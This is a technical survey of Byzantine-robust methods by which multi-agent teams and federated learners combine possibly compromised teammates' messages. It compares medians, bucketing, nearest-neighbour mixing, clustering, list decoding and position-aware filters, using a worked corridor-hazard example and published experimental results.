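Reports arrive in 14.5% of corridors, so a receiver that heeds them loses 0.145 per corridor on average. A receiver that ignores them loses 0.5, as does one whose median discards every lone report. The receiver doesn't need to know exactly how likely the witness is to be compromised, because heeding a report gives the lower average loss whenever the probability of a hazard, given the report, is above 0.1. Here that holds if the witness is less than about 47% likely to be compromised.

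Additional information can change the probability without adding another witness, although the table also includes a second witness for comparison.

| What else the receiver knows | Probability of a hazard |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% |
| The sender's record puts its chance of being compromised at 1% | 84% |
| The sender could not have seen the corridor | 5% |
| The receiver's own sensor, which detects nine in ten hazards and gives no false alarms, finds nothing | 5% |
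| A second witness, compromised independently with probability 0.1, reports the same hazard | 84% |
| A second witness, compromised whenever the first one is, reports the same hazard | 34% |

Information about who could have seen what, or from the receiver's own sensor, can bring the probability back to where it was before the report. If it does, the receiver should go in. The receiver's own observations are especially useful because an attacker who controls only teammates cannot change them. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Hypothesis Testing With Time-Varying Network Topology* (Wu, Carr and colleagues, 2020) gives each mobile agent one set of beliefs based only on what it has seen and another that can also draw on teammates' beliefs. Under mild assumptions, every honest agent's combined beliefs converge to the truth, even if the network is never connected. That result relies on repeated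 observation, and a receiver at a corridor may have time for only one observation.

A good record is weaker evidence, because an attacker can take over a teammate after it has earned one. The last two rows show why the f + 1 rule needs a hard limit on the number of compromised teammates. If an attacker who captures one radio usually captures them all, a second report adds little evidence.

The receiver can also look from a safe distance. If looking costs c and always reveals the truth, the receiver takes the detour only when the hazard is real, for an average total cost of c + 0.34. Looking first is therefore better than taking the detour immediately if c is less than about 0.66.

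### When a liar knows that its reports count

A compromised witness can exploit a receiver that always heeds reports. If the witness reports a hazard in every corridor, it causes a loss of 1 each time, twice the average loss it would cause by staying silent and letting the receiver run into real hazards. It can also steer the receiver along a route of its choice by selecting which corridors to report as hazardous.

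A receiver that remembers earlier reports can limit the effect of false ones. If hazards in different corridors are independent, an honest witness reports hazards in two consecutive corridors only once in 400 pairs. After two consecutive reports, the witness is 98% likely to be compromised, and the probability of a hazard in the second corridor is 7%, so the receiver should enter that corridor.

A more patient liar reports a hazard in one corridor out of twenty, chosen at random. An honest witness reports equally often, so the receiver can't tell them apart by the number of reports. Because most witnesses are honest, about nine in ten reports are now true, and the receiver still does better to heed them. But when its witness is the liar, the receiver runs into 95% of the real hazards, and its average loss is about 0.53 per corridor, slightly more than if it had no witness.

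A receiver that remembers reports can also come to distrust an honest teammate. A teammate in a burning wing will report one hazard after another, and a receiver that treats hazards as independent will soon conclude that the teammate is a liar. Suppose instead that a hazard in one corridor makes a hazard in the next 60% likely, with 5% of corridors still hazardous overall. After the same two reports, the probability of a hazard in the second corridor is about 25%, and the receiver should take the detour.

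## What do mixing and clustering achieve?

To weigh a lone report, a receiver needs knowledge about hazards and senders that it may not have. Two simpler methods average the messages with one another before taking the median, so that the median's inputs lie closer together. Clustering instead sorts unlike messages into separate groups. All three methods come from model training, where the messages are gradients or models.

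### Averaging random groups

In the bucketing method of Karimireddy and colleagues, the server randomly splits the n messages into buckets of s, averages each bucket, and applies a median or another robust rule to the averages.

Of the nine teammates around the bend, four honest ones report 0, three honest ones report 10 and the two compromised ones report 0. The honest average is 4.29, but the median of all nine messages is 0. With s = 2, the messages form four pairs with one left over. One shuffle gives the pairs (0, 10), (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), with a 0 left over. The averages are 5, 0, 5, 5 and 0, and their median is 5, which is close to the honest average. But if two of the 10s land in the same pair, three of the five averages are 0, and so is the median. The median is 5 in two thirds of all possible shuffles and 0 in the rest.

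Averaging helps because it reduces the spread of honest messages. Around the bend, the average squared distance between two honest messages is 57.1, and between the averages of two pairs of honest messages it is 28.6. In general, averaging honest messages in buckets of s divides the average squared distance by s.

However, a single compromised message corrupts the average of its whole bucket. Two compromised senders out of nine are 22% of the team, but with buckets of two they can corrupt two of the five averages, or 40%. With buckets of three, only three averages remain. In three shuffles out of four, the two compromised messages then land in different buckets, and the attackers control the median. Bucketing can multiply the compromised fraction by up to the bucket size s, so the server has to keep s times that fraction below the limit the aggregation rule tolerates. In the proofs by Karimireddy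 and colleagues, this limit is one half for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians and one quarter for Krum.

With the largest s that stays within the limit, the expected squared error becomes proportional to the compromised fraction. For the coordinate-wise median, the proof adds a factor for the length of the vector. The improvement is largest when there are few attackers. In the earlier example, where 1,000 honest teammates are split evenly between −1 and +1, a single compromised sender decides the median. With s = 500, which the limit allows, the median of the bucket averages is typically within a few hundredths of the honest average of 0.

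The guarantee holds only on average over shuffles. Training takes many steps, so unlucky shuffles tend to cancel out. But in the example with the bend, a receiver that shuffles once and then enters the corridor has a one in three chance of getting no sign of the fire. It could instead shuffle many times and average the medians, which gives 3.33.

### Averaging the nearest messages

Allouah and colleagues remove the randomness with nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each message by the average of the n − f messages closest to it, including the message itself:

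$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f} x_{i:j}$$

where $x_{i:j}$ is the j-th closest message to $x_i$. It then applies a robust rule to the n averages.

In the bend example, n − f is 7. When the compromised teammates report 0, there are six 0s and three 10s. The seven messages closest to a 0 are the six 0s and one 10, which average 1.43. The seven closest to a 10 are the three 10s and four 0s, which average 4.29. Six of the nine mixed messages are therefore 1.43, so the median of the nine is also 1.43. The table compares the methods for the three attacks used earlier.

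| The two compromised senders report | Median | Bucketing (s = 2), then median | Mixing (f = 2), then median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 5 (67%) or 0 (33%) | 1.43 |
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 5 (95%) or 10 (5%) | 7.14 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 10 | 10 (54%) or 5 (46%) | 4.29 |

In the last row, mixing recovers the honest average exactly. The extreme reports are too far away to be among the seven closest to any honest message, so all seven honest teammates end up with the same average. In the other two rows, the error falls to 2.86, from 4.29 in one and 5.71 in the other.

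Mixing makes messages similar because any two mixed messages are averages of n − f messages out of the same n, so they have at least n − 2f messages in common, or five of seven here. The spread of the honest messages also limits the damage a compromised message can do, because such a message can enter an honest sender's average only by displacing an honest message that is at least as far away.

Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing turns an (f, κ)-robust rule, whose squared error is at most κ times the honest variance, into one with

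$$\kappa' \;\le\; \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1)$$

Mixing lowers the median's κ from 4.01 to 0.04 when one of 1,001 senders is compromised. But when two of nine are compromised, the formula gives 20.2, which is worse than the 7.84 for the median alone. Mixing improves the median's bound only if fewer than about 9% of senders are compromised, so a team guarding against one attacker needs at least eleven senders to get a better bound. The theorem therefore offers small teams little, although the bounds are loose and mixing did help a team of nine in the table.

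Bucketing adds negligible computation, while mixing compares every pair of messages. The computation for these comparisons matters when the messages are gradients with millions of entries, but hardly matters for nine short reports.

### How much they helped in training

Karimireddy and colleagues repeated both of their digit-classification experiments on uneven data, this time with buckets of two. One experiment had no attackers and the other used the mimic attack. The table compares the new test accuracies, in per cent, with the earlier ones.

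| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

Bucketing recovered most of the accuracy that the two medians had lost even without an attacker, which means the classifiers learned many of the rare digits. It helped less under the mimic attack, and Krum still misclassified nearly half of the test images. In a further test with 53 machines, larger buckets made training faster. Buckets of two were good enough, though, and they still worked when close to a quarter of the machines were compromised.

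Allouah and colleagues found bucketing much less reliable. They trained digit classifiers on 17 machines, four of them compromised, with very uneven data, and ran five attacks against each rule. The table gives the accuracy under the most damaging attack, averaged over five runs. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
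| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Under the "a little is enough" attack, the geometric median reached 92% alone, 81% after mixing and 40% after bucketing, so either method can make a rule worse against a particular attack. Buckets of two would explain the drop after bucketing, since four compromised machines can corrupt four of nine buckets, or 44%. They would also explain why the last two rows agree after bucketing, because a trimmed mean that drops four of nine values from each end keeps only the middle one, which is the median.

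The two groups reached different conclusions about bucketing partly because they tested it differently. Allouah and colleagues tuned two of the attacks to do as much damage as possible and judged each method by its worst result. They were also comparing bucketing with their own method. But the worst result is more useful here because a defender can't choose the attack.

The difference was even larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. With two of 17 machines compromised and moderately uneven data, the geometric and coordinate-wise medians after bucketing finished close to 10% accuracy under the "a little is enough" attack, no better than guessing. All the rules gave much higher accuracy after nearest-neighbour mixing. Bucketing and mixing both reached good accuracy against a weaker attack, in which the compromised machines trained on false labels, but mixing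 got there faster.

The trimmed mean's κ is already of the best possible order without mixing, so the theory does not explain why mixing raised its worst result from 27% to 79%. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an analysis of average rather than worst cases would explain the improvement.

### An average dilutes what one sender knows

Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing are both designed to bring the aggregate closer to the honest average. That is the right target in training, because the goal is to lower the average loss over all honest machines, and the gradient of that average is the average of their gradients. But the honest average can mislead a receiver at a corridor, as in the example of the bend.

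The next table shows the output when some of nine honest teammates report 10 and the others report 0. The receiver still guards against two compromised teammates.

| Witnesses | Honest average | Median | Bucketing, then median | Mixing, then median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0 | 5 (67%) or 0 (33%) | 1.43 |
| 4 | 4.44 | 0 | 5 (95%) or 0 (5%) | 2.86 |
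| 5 | 5.56 | 10 | 5 (95%) or 10 (5%) | 7.14 |

Mixing and clustering improve on the median because they respond once there are three witnesses, while the median needs five. They still ignore the witnesses when there are only one or two, as any rule with a finite κ must. With three or four witnesses, the output is much lower than the hazard level, so a receiver that avoids corridors rated above 5 will walk into a fire that three teammates have reported as a 10.

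In this example, the receiver could learn to treat an output of 1.43 as a warning, because two liars cannot move the output away from 0. But if honest reports of a clear corridor vary by a point or two, the receiver may not be able to tell a 1.43 from noise, because the method has turned a strong signal from a few senders into a weak one.

Mixing preserves some information that the median alone loses. In the building with five corridors, each with a hazard of 9 and one witness, the coordinate-wise median is 0 everywhere. If the receiver guards against one compromised teammate, mixing first averages each message with the three nearest to it. All the messages are equally far apart, so suppose ties go to the sender with the lowest number. The median is then 2.25 for four corridors and 0 for the fifth, so the receiver learns of four hazards at a quarter of their true size and misses the fifth.

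### Keeping the groups apart

Clustering avoids dilution by averaging only messages that resemble one another. In *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment*, Ghosh, Hong and colleagues (2019) observe that people who read news on their phones may care about politics, sports or fashion. A single model would suit none of these groups well, so the aim is to train one for each.

The method has three stages. Each machine first fits a model to its own data and sends it to the server. The server then sorts the models into K groups. Finally, the machines in each group train a joint model, and the server combines their gradients with a trimmed mean or another robust rule.

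Ghosh and colleagues do the sorting with a version of K-means, a standard clustering method that alternates between assigning each point to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. To resist outliers, their version finds each group's geometric median, discards points beyond a certain distance from it, and averages the rest.

In the bend example, suppose the two compromised teammates both report 7, and clustering starts with one centre at 0 and the other at 10. The 7s join the cluster of 10s. The geometric median of 7, 7, 10, 10 and 10 is 10, so if the permitted distance is 2, the method discards the 7s. The receiver gets 0 from one group and 10 from the other. Each is correct for its side of the bend, and a single value could not have represented both.

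Clustering also tightens the median's guarantee, because the honest spread is 4.95 over all seven honest teammates but zero inside each group.

### How many honest members each group needs

The attackers can all join the same group. If a group has M honest members and f compromised senders join it, the compromised fraction is

$$\frac{f}{M+f}$$

This is below one half only if M is greater than f. Ghosh and colleagues require M to be greater than f for every group, since the server doesn't know which group the attackers will choose.

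A group with three honest senders can withstand two attackers, because only two of its five members are compromised. A group with two honest senders would be evenly split between honest senders and attackers. If only two honest teammates had been past the bend, the group would contain 7, 7, 10 and 10. Every number from 7 to 10 would then be a geometric median, and the receiver could not tell from the messages which pair was lying.

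A group needs f + 1 honest members to withstand f attackers, which together make the 2f + 1 potential witnesses required earlier. K groups therefore need at least K(f + 1) honest senders, which limits how finely the receiver can divide the team. Seven honest teammates facing two attackers can form two groups, as they do around the bend, but not three. With two attackers, four separate viewpoints would need twelve honest teammates, while a single group would need only three.

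The method also needs clear gaps between groups, which attackers can try to fill. Suppose a receiver groups messages that lie within 5 of each other, directly or through a chain of other messages. One compromised teammate who reports 5 then joins the 0s to the 10s, and the receiver again has a single group of unlike messages.

Clustering puts a lone witness in a group of its own. This preserves its report of 10, which averaging would have reduced to 1.11, but a group with one honest member fails the condition as soon as one teammate may be compromised. Two liars can also form their own group. The receiver can rely on a group of identical reports only if the group has more than f members, as when it counts witnesses.

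### Who chooses the group

Tao, Yang and Kulkarni's *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (2023) lets each machine choose its own group. The server sends every machine all K current models. Each honest machine joins the group whose model best fits its own data and sends a gradient for that model. A compromised machine may report any group. The server takes the median or trimmed mean of the gradients in each group, updates the models and repeats the process. Because the machines choose again in every round, they can correct early mistakes, whereas the method of Ghosh and colleagues fixes the groups once it has formed them.

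The proof needs stronger assumptions when machines choose their own groups. Tao and colleagues can guarantee only that a quarter of a group's honest machines choose correctly in a given round, so that quarter has to outnumber the attackers. Each group therefore needs more than eight times as many honest members as there are attackers. With two attackers, that means at least 17 honest members instead of three. The proof also needs starting models that are close to the right ones.

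Choosing the group that fits best suits a machine that wants a model for its own data, but it suits a receiver less well. A receiver that stands before the bend has observed no hazard, so the group that best fits its observations is the one that reports 0. It would choose teammates who know what it already knows, when it needs to hear from those who have seen something else. Choosing by fit is useful only if the receiver's own sensors provide evidence about the disputed fact. Otherwise the receiver has to choose by how harmful a mistake would be, for example by acting on the most serious hazard that any group of more than f members reports.

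### Tests with attackers who did not gang up

In simulations by Ghosh and colleagues, robust clustering beat ordinary clustering. They generated 100 machines in five groups, plus noise and outliers, and started with 60% of the honest machines in the right group. The share of misplaced machines fell quickly with their method but settled at 40% with K-means, and the final K-means models had at least 53% more error. Even with robust clustering, using an ordinary mean instead of a trimmed mean in the last stage raised the error by at least 29%.

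They also tested the method on a Yahoo dataset of search queries, which they divided into four groups, and estimated the average features of each. With 80 adversarial machines, 30% of the total, the error was 0.125, against 0.256 for K-means with ordinary averaging. If 80 machines are 30%, there were about 187 honest ones, so the smallest group had at most 46. All 80 attackers would have overwhelmed that group if they had joined it. The method succeeded because the researchers scattered the attackers at random, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform against attackers who pick a target.

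Tao and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation. Every group had 38 honest machines, and 5% of all machines were compromised, so there were four attackers with two groups and 30 with fifteen. The attackers joined whichever group fitted their data. If all 30 had joined one group, they would have made up 44% of it, far more than the 5% that the server's trimmed mean was set to drop from each end. Even without such coordination, all the methods did worse as the number of groups grew. The method of Ghosh and colleagues was best for models with 20 or 50 parameters and worst for larger ones, where its clustering stage made more mistakes.

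### Agents that act

*Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control* (Fallah, Toso and Anderson, 2025) applies related methods to fleets of robots that do not all move in the same way. Each robot has to learn how its position and speed respond to its controls, and it learns faster if it pools data with similar robots. A robot joins the group whose current model best predicts its movements, and a server combines the robots' model updates with a robust rule.

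Fallah and colleagues measure regret, the extra cost a robot incurs because it does not have the best controller from the start. Their bound has four parts:

- The main part shrinks with the square root of the number of honest robots in the group, so four honest robots halve it.
- Robots in the wrong group add a cost that falls exponentially as each robot collects more data.
- Compromised robots add a cost that depends on the robust rule, and for a trimmed mean it is small when they are few.
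- Differences between honest robots in the same group add a cost that keeps growing in proportion to time.

The last part of the regret comes from groups that are too broad. Narrower groups would reduce this part but increase the main part, because they have fewer honest members. In simulations with wheeled robots, regret still grew more slowly than time when 10%, 20% or 30% of each group was compromised. The trimmed mean did slightly better than the geometric median.

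These results assume an honest majority in every group, and Fallah and colleagues leave attackers who misreport their group to future work. This is a large gap because misreporting can break that assumption. Suppose two groups each have six honest robots and four compromised ones. If all eight compromised robots claim to belong to the same group, they outnumber its six honest members.

*Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that explore separate copies of one environment. Each agent reports an average, such as the average reward for an action, and the number of observations behind it. The server computes a range around each average that should contain the true value, and the range is wider for agents with fewer observations. It then finds the largest set of agents whose ranges all overlap and takes a weighted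 average of their reports. In effect, it clusters the agents, keeps the largest cluster and discards the others.

An agent that has seen much more than the rest gets little extra weight, because the server cuts the 2f largest observation counts down to the next largest. With nine agents, of which f = 2 may be compromised, an agent with 1,000 observations counts as having 10 if all the others have 10. Chen and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable, because a compromised agent could also claim to have made 1,000 observations. Their error bound doesn't apply if fewer than 2f + 1 agents have any data on an action.

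One method makes honest agents alike by having them all follow the same policy at any time, so they collect similar amounts of data about the same situations. The guarantee for the whole learning process then holds if the team has at least 3f + 1 agents. Sharing a policy is sensible when every agent has its own copy of the environment, but in a search team it would send everyone down the same corridor.

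Fallah and colleagues simulate robots that share updates to a model, and Chen and colleagues analyse agents that share statistics about a common environment. Of the methods, these are the closest to messages between acting teammates, but neither combines reports of what one agent has seen and another has not. The tests of bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing used gradients, as did those of Tao and colleagues, while Ghosh and colleagues clustered trained models and then combined gradients. All this evidence concerns quantities that agents refine over many rounds, but a receiver that acts on a message once has no later round in which to correct a mistake.

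### Returning several answers

Clustering that relies on a majority in each group fails when attackers outnumber the honest members. List-decodable estimation handles this case by returning a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth.

In the simplest case, at least t of the n senders are honest witnesses who all report the same correct value, and the others may send anything. The receiver lists every value that at least t senders reported. The correct value must be on the list, which has at most n/t entries because each entry needs t senders of its own.

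With nine senders and t = 3, three honest witnesses may report 10 while six compromised teammates report 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 and 5. The list is then 0, 5 and 10, which includes the honest value, whereas a median would return 5. The receiver doesn't know which entry is right, but it has only three possibilities to check with its own sensors, and if it can't check them, it can prepare for the worst.

When the data are noisy, the entries are estimates instead of exact values and are harder to find. Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant developed the idea for statistical data in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017). Ghosh and colleagues say that paper's model is similar to their own, but that its algorithm needs a lot of computation and is hard to implement. These drawbacks should matter less for a handful of short messages than for large models.

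The list is short only if several witnesses agree. Attackers can't remove the correct value, but they can add up to f/t false ones, so fewer witnesses mean more candidates. With only one witness, t is 1 and the list contains every value anyone sent.

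## What do role-aware and viewpoint-aware checks achieve?

The median, mixing and clustering all compare messages with one another. A receiver that knows where its teammates are can instead compare each message with what an honest teammate at that location would send. In the corridor example, four teammates in other rooms would send 0 whether or not there is a fire, so their zeros give the receiver no reason to doubt the 9.

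In terms of probability, a message m from a sender with position or role p should multiply the odds that the sender is honest by

$$\frac{P(m \mid \text{honest},\, p,\, o)}{P(m \mid \text{compromised},\, p,\, o)}$$

where o is whatever the receiver already knows about the things that p allows a sender to see. A median uses neither p nor o. If o contains nothing about the reported fact, and a compromised sender would imitate an honest one, the ratio is 1 and the message leaves the odds unchanged. The methods below get o from different places.

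### Silence from teammates who could not see

The simplest check concerns teammates who fail to report something. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, apply it to cars and roadside sensors around a road junction. Each detects objects with a laser scanner and sends a central computer its position, the objects it is tracking and its estimated field of view. The computer merges these reports into one picture of the junction and keeps a trust score for every sender and every object.

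If the merged picture contains an object that a sender has not reported, the computer checks whether the object lay in that sender's field of view. If it did, the missing report lowers trust in the object. It also lowers trust in the sender if the object is well trusted, and raises trust in the sender if the object is not. If the object lay outside the field of view, the missing report has no effect. Earlier work often modelled the field of view as a fixed circle, which would wrongly treat a pedestrian hidden behind a parked lorry as visible to the car. MATE instead traces the laser beams to the obstacles that stop them, and repeats this for every frame.

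An object's trust score is α/(α + β), where α is the running total of evidence for the object and β is the running total of evidence against it. A sender that reports the object adds its own trust score to α, and a sender that should have seen the object but did not report it adds its score to β. Suppose each of nine teammates has a trust score of 0.8, and one of them reports an object in ten successive updates while the other eight do not report it. In the table, α and β both start at 1 and the senders' scores stay constant.

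| Silent teammates with the object in view | α | β | Trust in the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 17 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 9 | 65 | 0.12 |

If the receiver ignored fields of view, every lone report would fall in the last row. When the receiver considers them, a report from an honest witness who is alone past the bend falls in the first row, so the method solves the problem of the irrelevant zeros.

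A liar who is alone past the bend also reaches the first row. The score rises with each repeated report, although ten reports from one sender are hardly better evidence than one. Trust in the object then feeds back into trust in the sender, so by this calculation a lone liar can raise trust in itself. MATE limits this effect by letting scores drift back towards their starting values. It can also give negative evidence extra weight, but negative evidence needs a second observer. Hallyburton and Pajic say their method works when fields of view at least partly overlap. They also suggest deploying a few highly trusted senders to outweigh the rest, which replaces some of the missing redundancy with prior knowledge.

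The MATE experiments used CARLA, a driving simulator, with four agents at each junction. The attacks inserted false objects into a compromised agent's data, deleted real ones or moved them. MATE removed 94% of the tracking error the attacks added, and it identified compromised agents with nearly 90% accuracy. These are good results for junctions covered by several sensors from different sides. Neither figure separates objects that only one agent could see from objects that several could see.

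### Predicting one view from another

The receiver can use a field of view to judge whether a teammate could have seen something, but not to predict what its message should contain. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, predict that content from the messages of other teammates nearby. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model of how values at different places vary together. Trained on honest observations, it gives the correlation the receiver should expect between two teammates' messages, given their relative position.

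The receiver then considers three explanations for each neighbour's message:

- The neighbour is truthful, so its message should correlate with the others as the model predicts.
- The neighbour is telling a plausible lie. Its message looks like an ordinary observation but has no connection with the neighbour's real surroundings.
- The neighbour is telling an implausible lie, and its message could be anything.

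An assignment h gives one of these explanations to every neighbour. The receiver uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each assignment, and the confidence in neighbour i is the total probability of those in which i is truthful:

$$c(i) = \sum_{h\,:\; i \text{ truthful in } h} P(h \mid \text{messages, positions})$$

Before adding up the messages, the receiver multiplies each by its confidence. If every confidence is 1, the result is the same as with no filter.

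A small example shows how position affects the receiver's confidence in a neighbour. Suppose a message is a single number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the receiver's own value is 1, and the receiver assigns probability 0.9 to the neighbour being truthful. The next table gives its confidence in the neighbour after the message arrives, leaving out implausible lies.

| Expected correlation between the two views | Neighbour sends 1 | Neighbour sends −1 |
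|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 79% |
| 0 | 90% | 90% |

Disagreement is strong evidence of a lie when two views should be nearly the same, but it is no evidence when they should be unrelated, so in that case the neighbour keeps its initial confidence. A lone witness in a distant room would therefore keep most of its influence, whereas a median would discard its report. A liar in that room would also keep most of its influence, as long as its lie is plausible.

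The prediction is only as good as the learned correlation. Mitchell and colleagues make that correlation depend only on relative position, so it doesn't account for walls. Suppose two teammates stand two metres apart, one on each side of the bend, and most pairs that close saw nearly the same thing in training. The teammate facing the fire then falls into the top right cell of the table, and the filter suppresses its honest report. Tracing lines of sight, as MATE does, would avoid this mistake. The filter might also treat an honest report of a fire as a lie if the training data contained no fires.

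Mitchell and colleagues first tested the filter on image classification. Six agents each saw a 9 × 9 patch of a 32 × 32 photograph and together decided whether the photograph showed an aeroplane or a car. One agent could be an attacker, and the attackers differed in what they knew about the team. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score 50.

| Attacker | Description | No filter | Filter |
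|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 75.0 | 76.2 |
| Faulty | Sends messages with no goal | 74.2 | 74.6 |
| Naive | Knows the team's encoder and policy, but not that a filter exists | 50.2 | 75.2 |
| Cautious | Keeps its messages within the normal range | 54.9 | 73.5 |
| Omniscient | Trains against the filter itself | 50.2 | 63.5 |

Without a filter, the omniscient attacker is the same as the naive one, so the two have the same score. The filter removed almost all the harm from the naive and cautious attackers. The omniscient attacker usually escaped detection, but its messages had to look honest, so it did less damage than an attacker facing no filter.

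Another comparison isolates the value of knowing positions. Against the same cautious attacker, a filter that used relative positions reached 73.5%, while a simpler one that judged the plausibility of each message on its own reached 54.0%.

The receiver still has to choose the largest number of liars it will consider. In a test with eight agents, three of them cautious attackers, accuracy was 70.7% when the receiver allowed for three liars, 53.6% when it allowed for two and 52.2% when it allowed for one. When there was only one liar, allowing for three lowered accuracy by less than two points, so overestimating the number of liars is safer here than with a trimmed mean.

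### The cost without an attacker

Mitchell and colleagues included a median in their second experiment, which also allows a comparison of clean performance, as few of the other tests do. Six agents had to visit every free cell of a 24 × 24 grid as fast as possible. The attacker was a selfish agent that misled the others so that it could cover as many cells as possible itself. The table shows the percentage of free cells covered after 58 steps, the minimum a perfect team would need.

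| Method | No attacker | Naive attacker | Attacker trained against the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 45.9 | | |
| Undefended | 71.9 | 44.5 | |
| Median | 50.9 | 55.9 | |
| Position-based filter | 70.4 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Communication added 26 points when nobody attacked. The median kept only 5 of those points (19%), while the position-based filter kept 94%. The median did poorly even though the agents' 16 × 16-cell windows must often have overlapped, which gave their messages a fair amount of redundancy. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the median filters out most honest messages along with the malicious ones.

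The test was somewhat unfair to the median, because the team had learned its policy with summed messages and the researchers replaced the sum with a median only afterwards. A team trained with the median from the start might have lost less. The team using the median also scored higher with an attacker than without one, because the selfish agent covered a lot of ground itself.

A stronger reservation is that all the honest agents share one encoder and know the relative positions of their neighbours. Without the shared encoder, the filter could not compare their messages. Mitchell and colleagues explicitly exclude teams whose members differ, so their results cover honest messages that differ because of position, not role, sensor or training.

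### Checking a message against the receiver's memory

The receiver can also check messages against its own observations. Yu and colleagues give the example of a search in which a message places the target at a spot the receiver has already searched. Their method, ADMAC, learns to give each message a reliability score between 0 and 1 based on the message, the receiver's current observation and its memory of earlier observations.

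The score then limits how far the message can affect the receiver's action. The receiver starts with a list of preferences, one number for each possible action, based on its own memory. Each message adds its own list, multiplied by the message's score:

$$v = f_B(h) + \sum_j w_j\, f_M(o, m_j)$$

Here h is the memory, o the current observation, $m_j$ the message from teammate j and $w_j$ its score. The functions $f_B$ and $f_M$ are neural networks. The softmax turns the preferences v into probabilities, with higher preferences giving higher probabilities.

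Suppose the receiver's own preferences are 2 for entering the corridor and 0 for a detour, and a warning adds 4 to the detour. With a score of 1, the receiver takes the detour with probability 88%. A score of 0.5 lowers this to 50%, and a score of 0.1 to 17%. Yu and colleagues prove that a higher score always raises the probability of the action that the message favours most.

Adding preferences, unlike averaging messages, lets eight teammates with nothing to report avoid diluting a single warning. Each can add the same number to every action, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

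To train the reliability score, Yu and colleagues first train the team without attacks. They then replace some messages with random or malicious ones. They label every message as reliable if it favours the action the receiver would most probably have taken without interference, and unreliable otherwise. A classifier learns to predict these labels from about 300,000 examples.

The labels mark a message as reliable if it favours the best action, even if it was tampered with, and as unreliable if it favours another action, even if it was honest. An honest warning of a fire should get the right label in training, because the researchers know what the receiver would have done with true messages. In use, however, the classifier sees only the message and the receiver's own information. If the receiver's observation and memory contain nothing about the corridor, the score can reflect only how the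 message looks and how often similar messages were useful in training. That frequency depends on how many messages the researchers corrupted, and how.

Yu and colleagues tested the parts of ADMAC separately against an attacker that altered each message with probability 0.3. The additive structure alone did not worsen results when there was no attack, and sometimes gave a little protection. Adding the reliability score gave considerable protection, especially against attackers who chose their messages to do damage. A hypothetical classifier that always told useful messages from useless ones did best, and the real classifier came closer to it on tasks where it was more accurate.

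The ADMAC paper acknowledges that the method is less robust when messages are likely to carry unique information, as a lone witness's would, because their reliability is hard to judge. ADMAC still had the best overall results on three tasks, including Treasure Hunt, which has lone witnesses. The kinds of attack used may have helped, because they added noise or chose messages for the damage they would do. A false location that looked like an honest one would be harder to recognise.

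Another option is to repair a message instead of scoring it. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) filters incoming messages in two stages, and Yu and colleagues describe its approach as correcting the altered ones. They doubt that this is practical, because a useful message contains information the receiver lacks and therefore cannot restore once an attacker has replaced it. This objection is strongest when only one teammate has seen something. If several teammates have seen the same fire, the others' messages can supply the information missing from the altered one.

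### Several views of one state

Yuan, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification*, do not try to separate honest messages from false ones. Their method, CroMAC, treats every message as a partial view of one underlying state and combines the views into an estimate of that state. A neural network turns each message into a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$, where a large variance means that the message contains little information. The combined estimate is

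$$\mu = \frac{\sum_j \mu_j/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

so precise views count for more than vague ones. During training, the method has access to the true state and adjusts the networks until the combined estimate resembles it.

This rule suits pooling different facts. Suppose one of nine teammates reports a hazard of 10 with a variance of 1. The others have not seen the corridor, so they send 0 with a variance of 100. The rule gives an estimate of 9.3, while the mean is 1.11 and the median is 0. The variance distinguishes a 0 that means "no hazard" from one that means "not observed".

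It also lets a single compromised agent badly distort the estimate. If one of the other eight is compromised and finds a message that the network turns into 0 with a variance of 0.01, the estimate falls to 0.1 and no longer indicates a fire. Yuan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an attacker can alter every message on every channel, but can change each entry by at most a small amount ε. Within that limit, they calculate how far the estimated value of each action could move, and train the agents so that the best action stays the best even in the worst case.

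The table compares CroMAC with AME, the voting scheme of Sun and colleagues. It gives the percentage of successful episodes without interference and under the kind of attack used in training.

| Task | No attack, CroMAC | No attack, AME | Attack, CroMAC | Attack, AME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 93 | 98 | 91 | 62 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 71 | 77 | 64 | 47 |
| Traffic Junction | 31 | 12 | 37 | 12 |
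| StarCraft combat | 65 | 38 | 59 | 38 |

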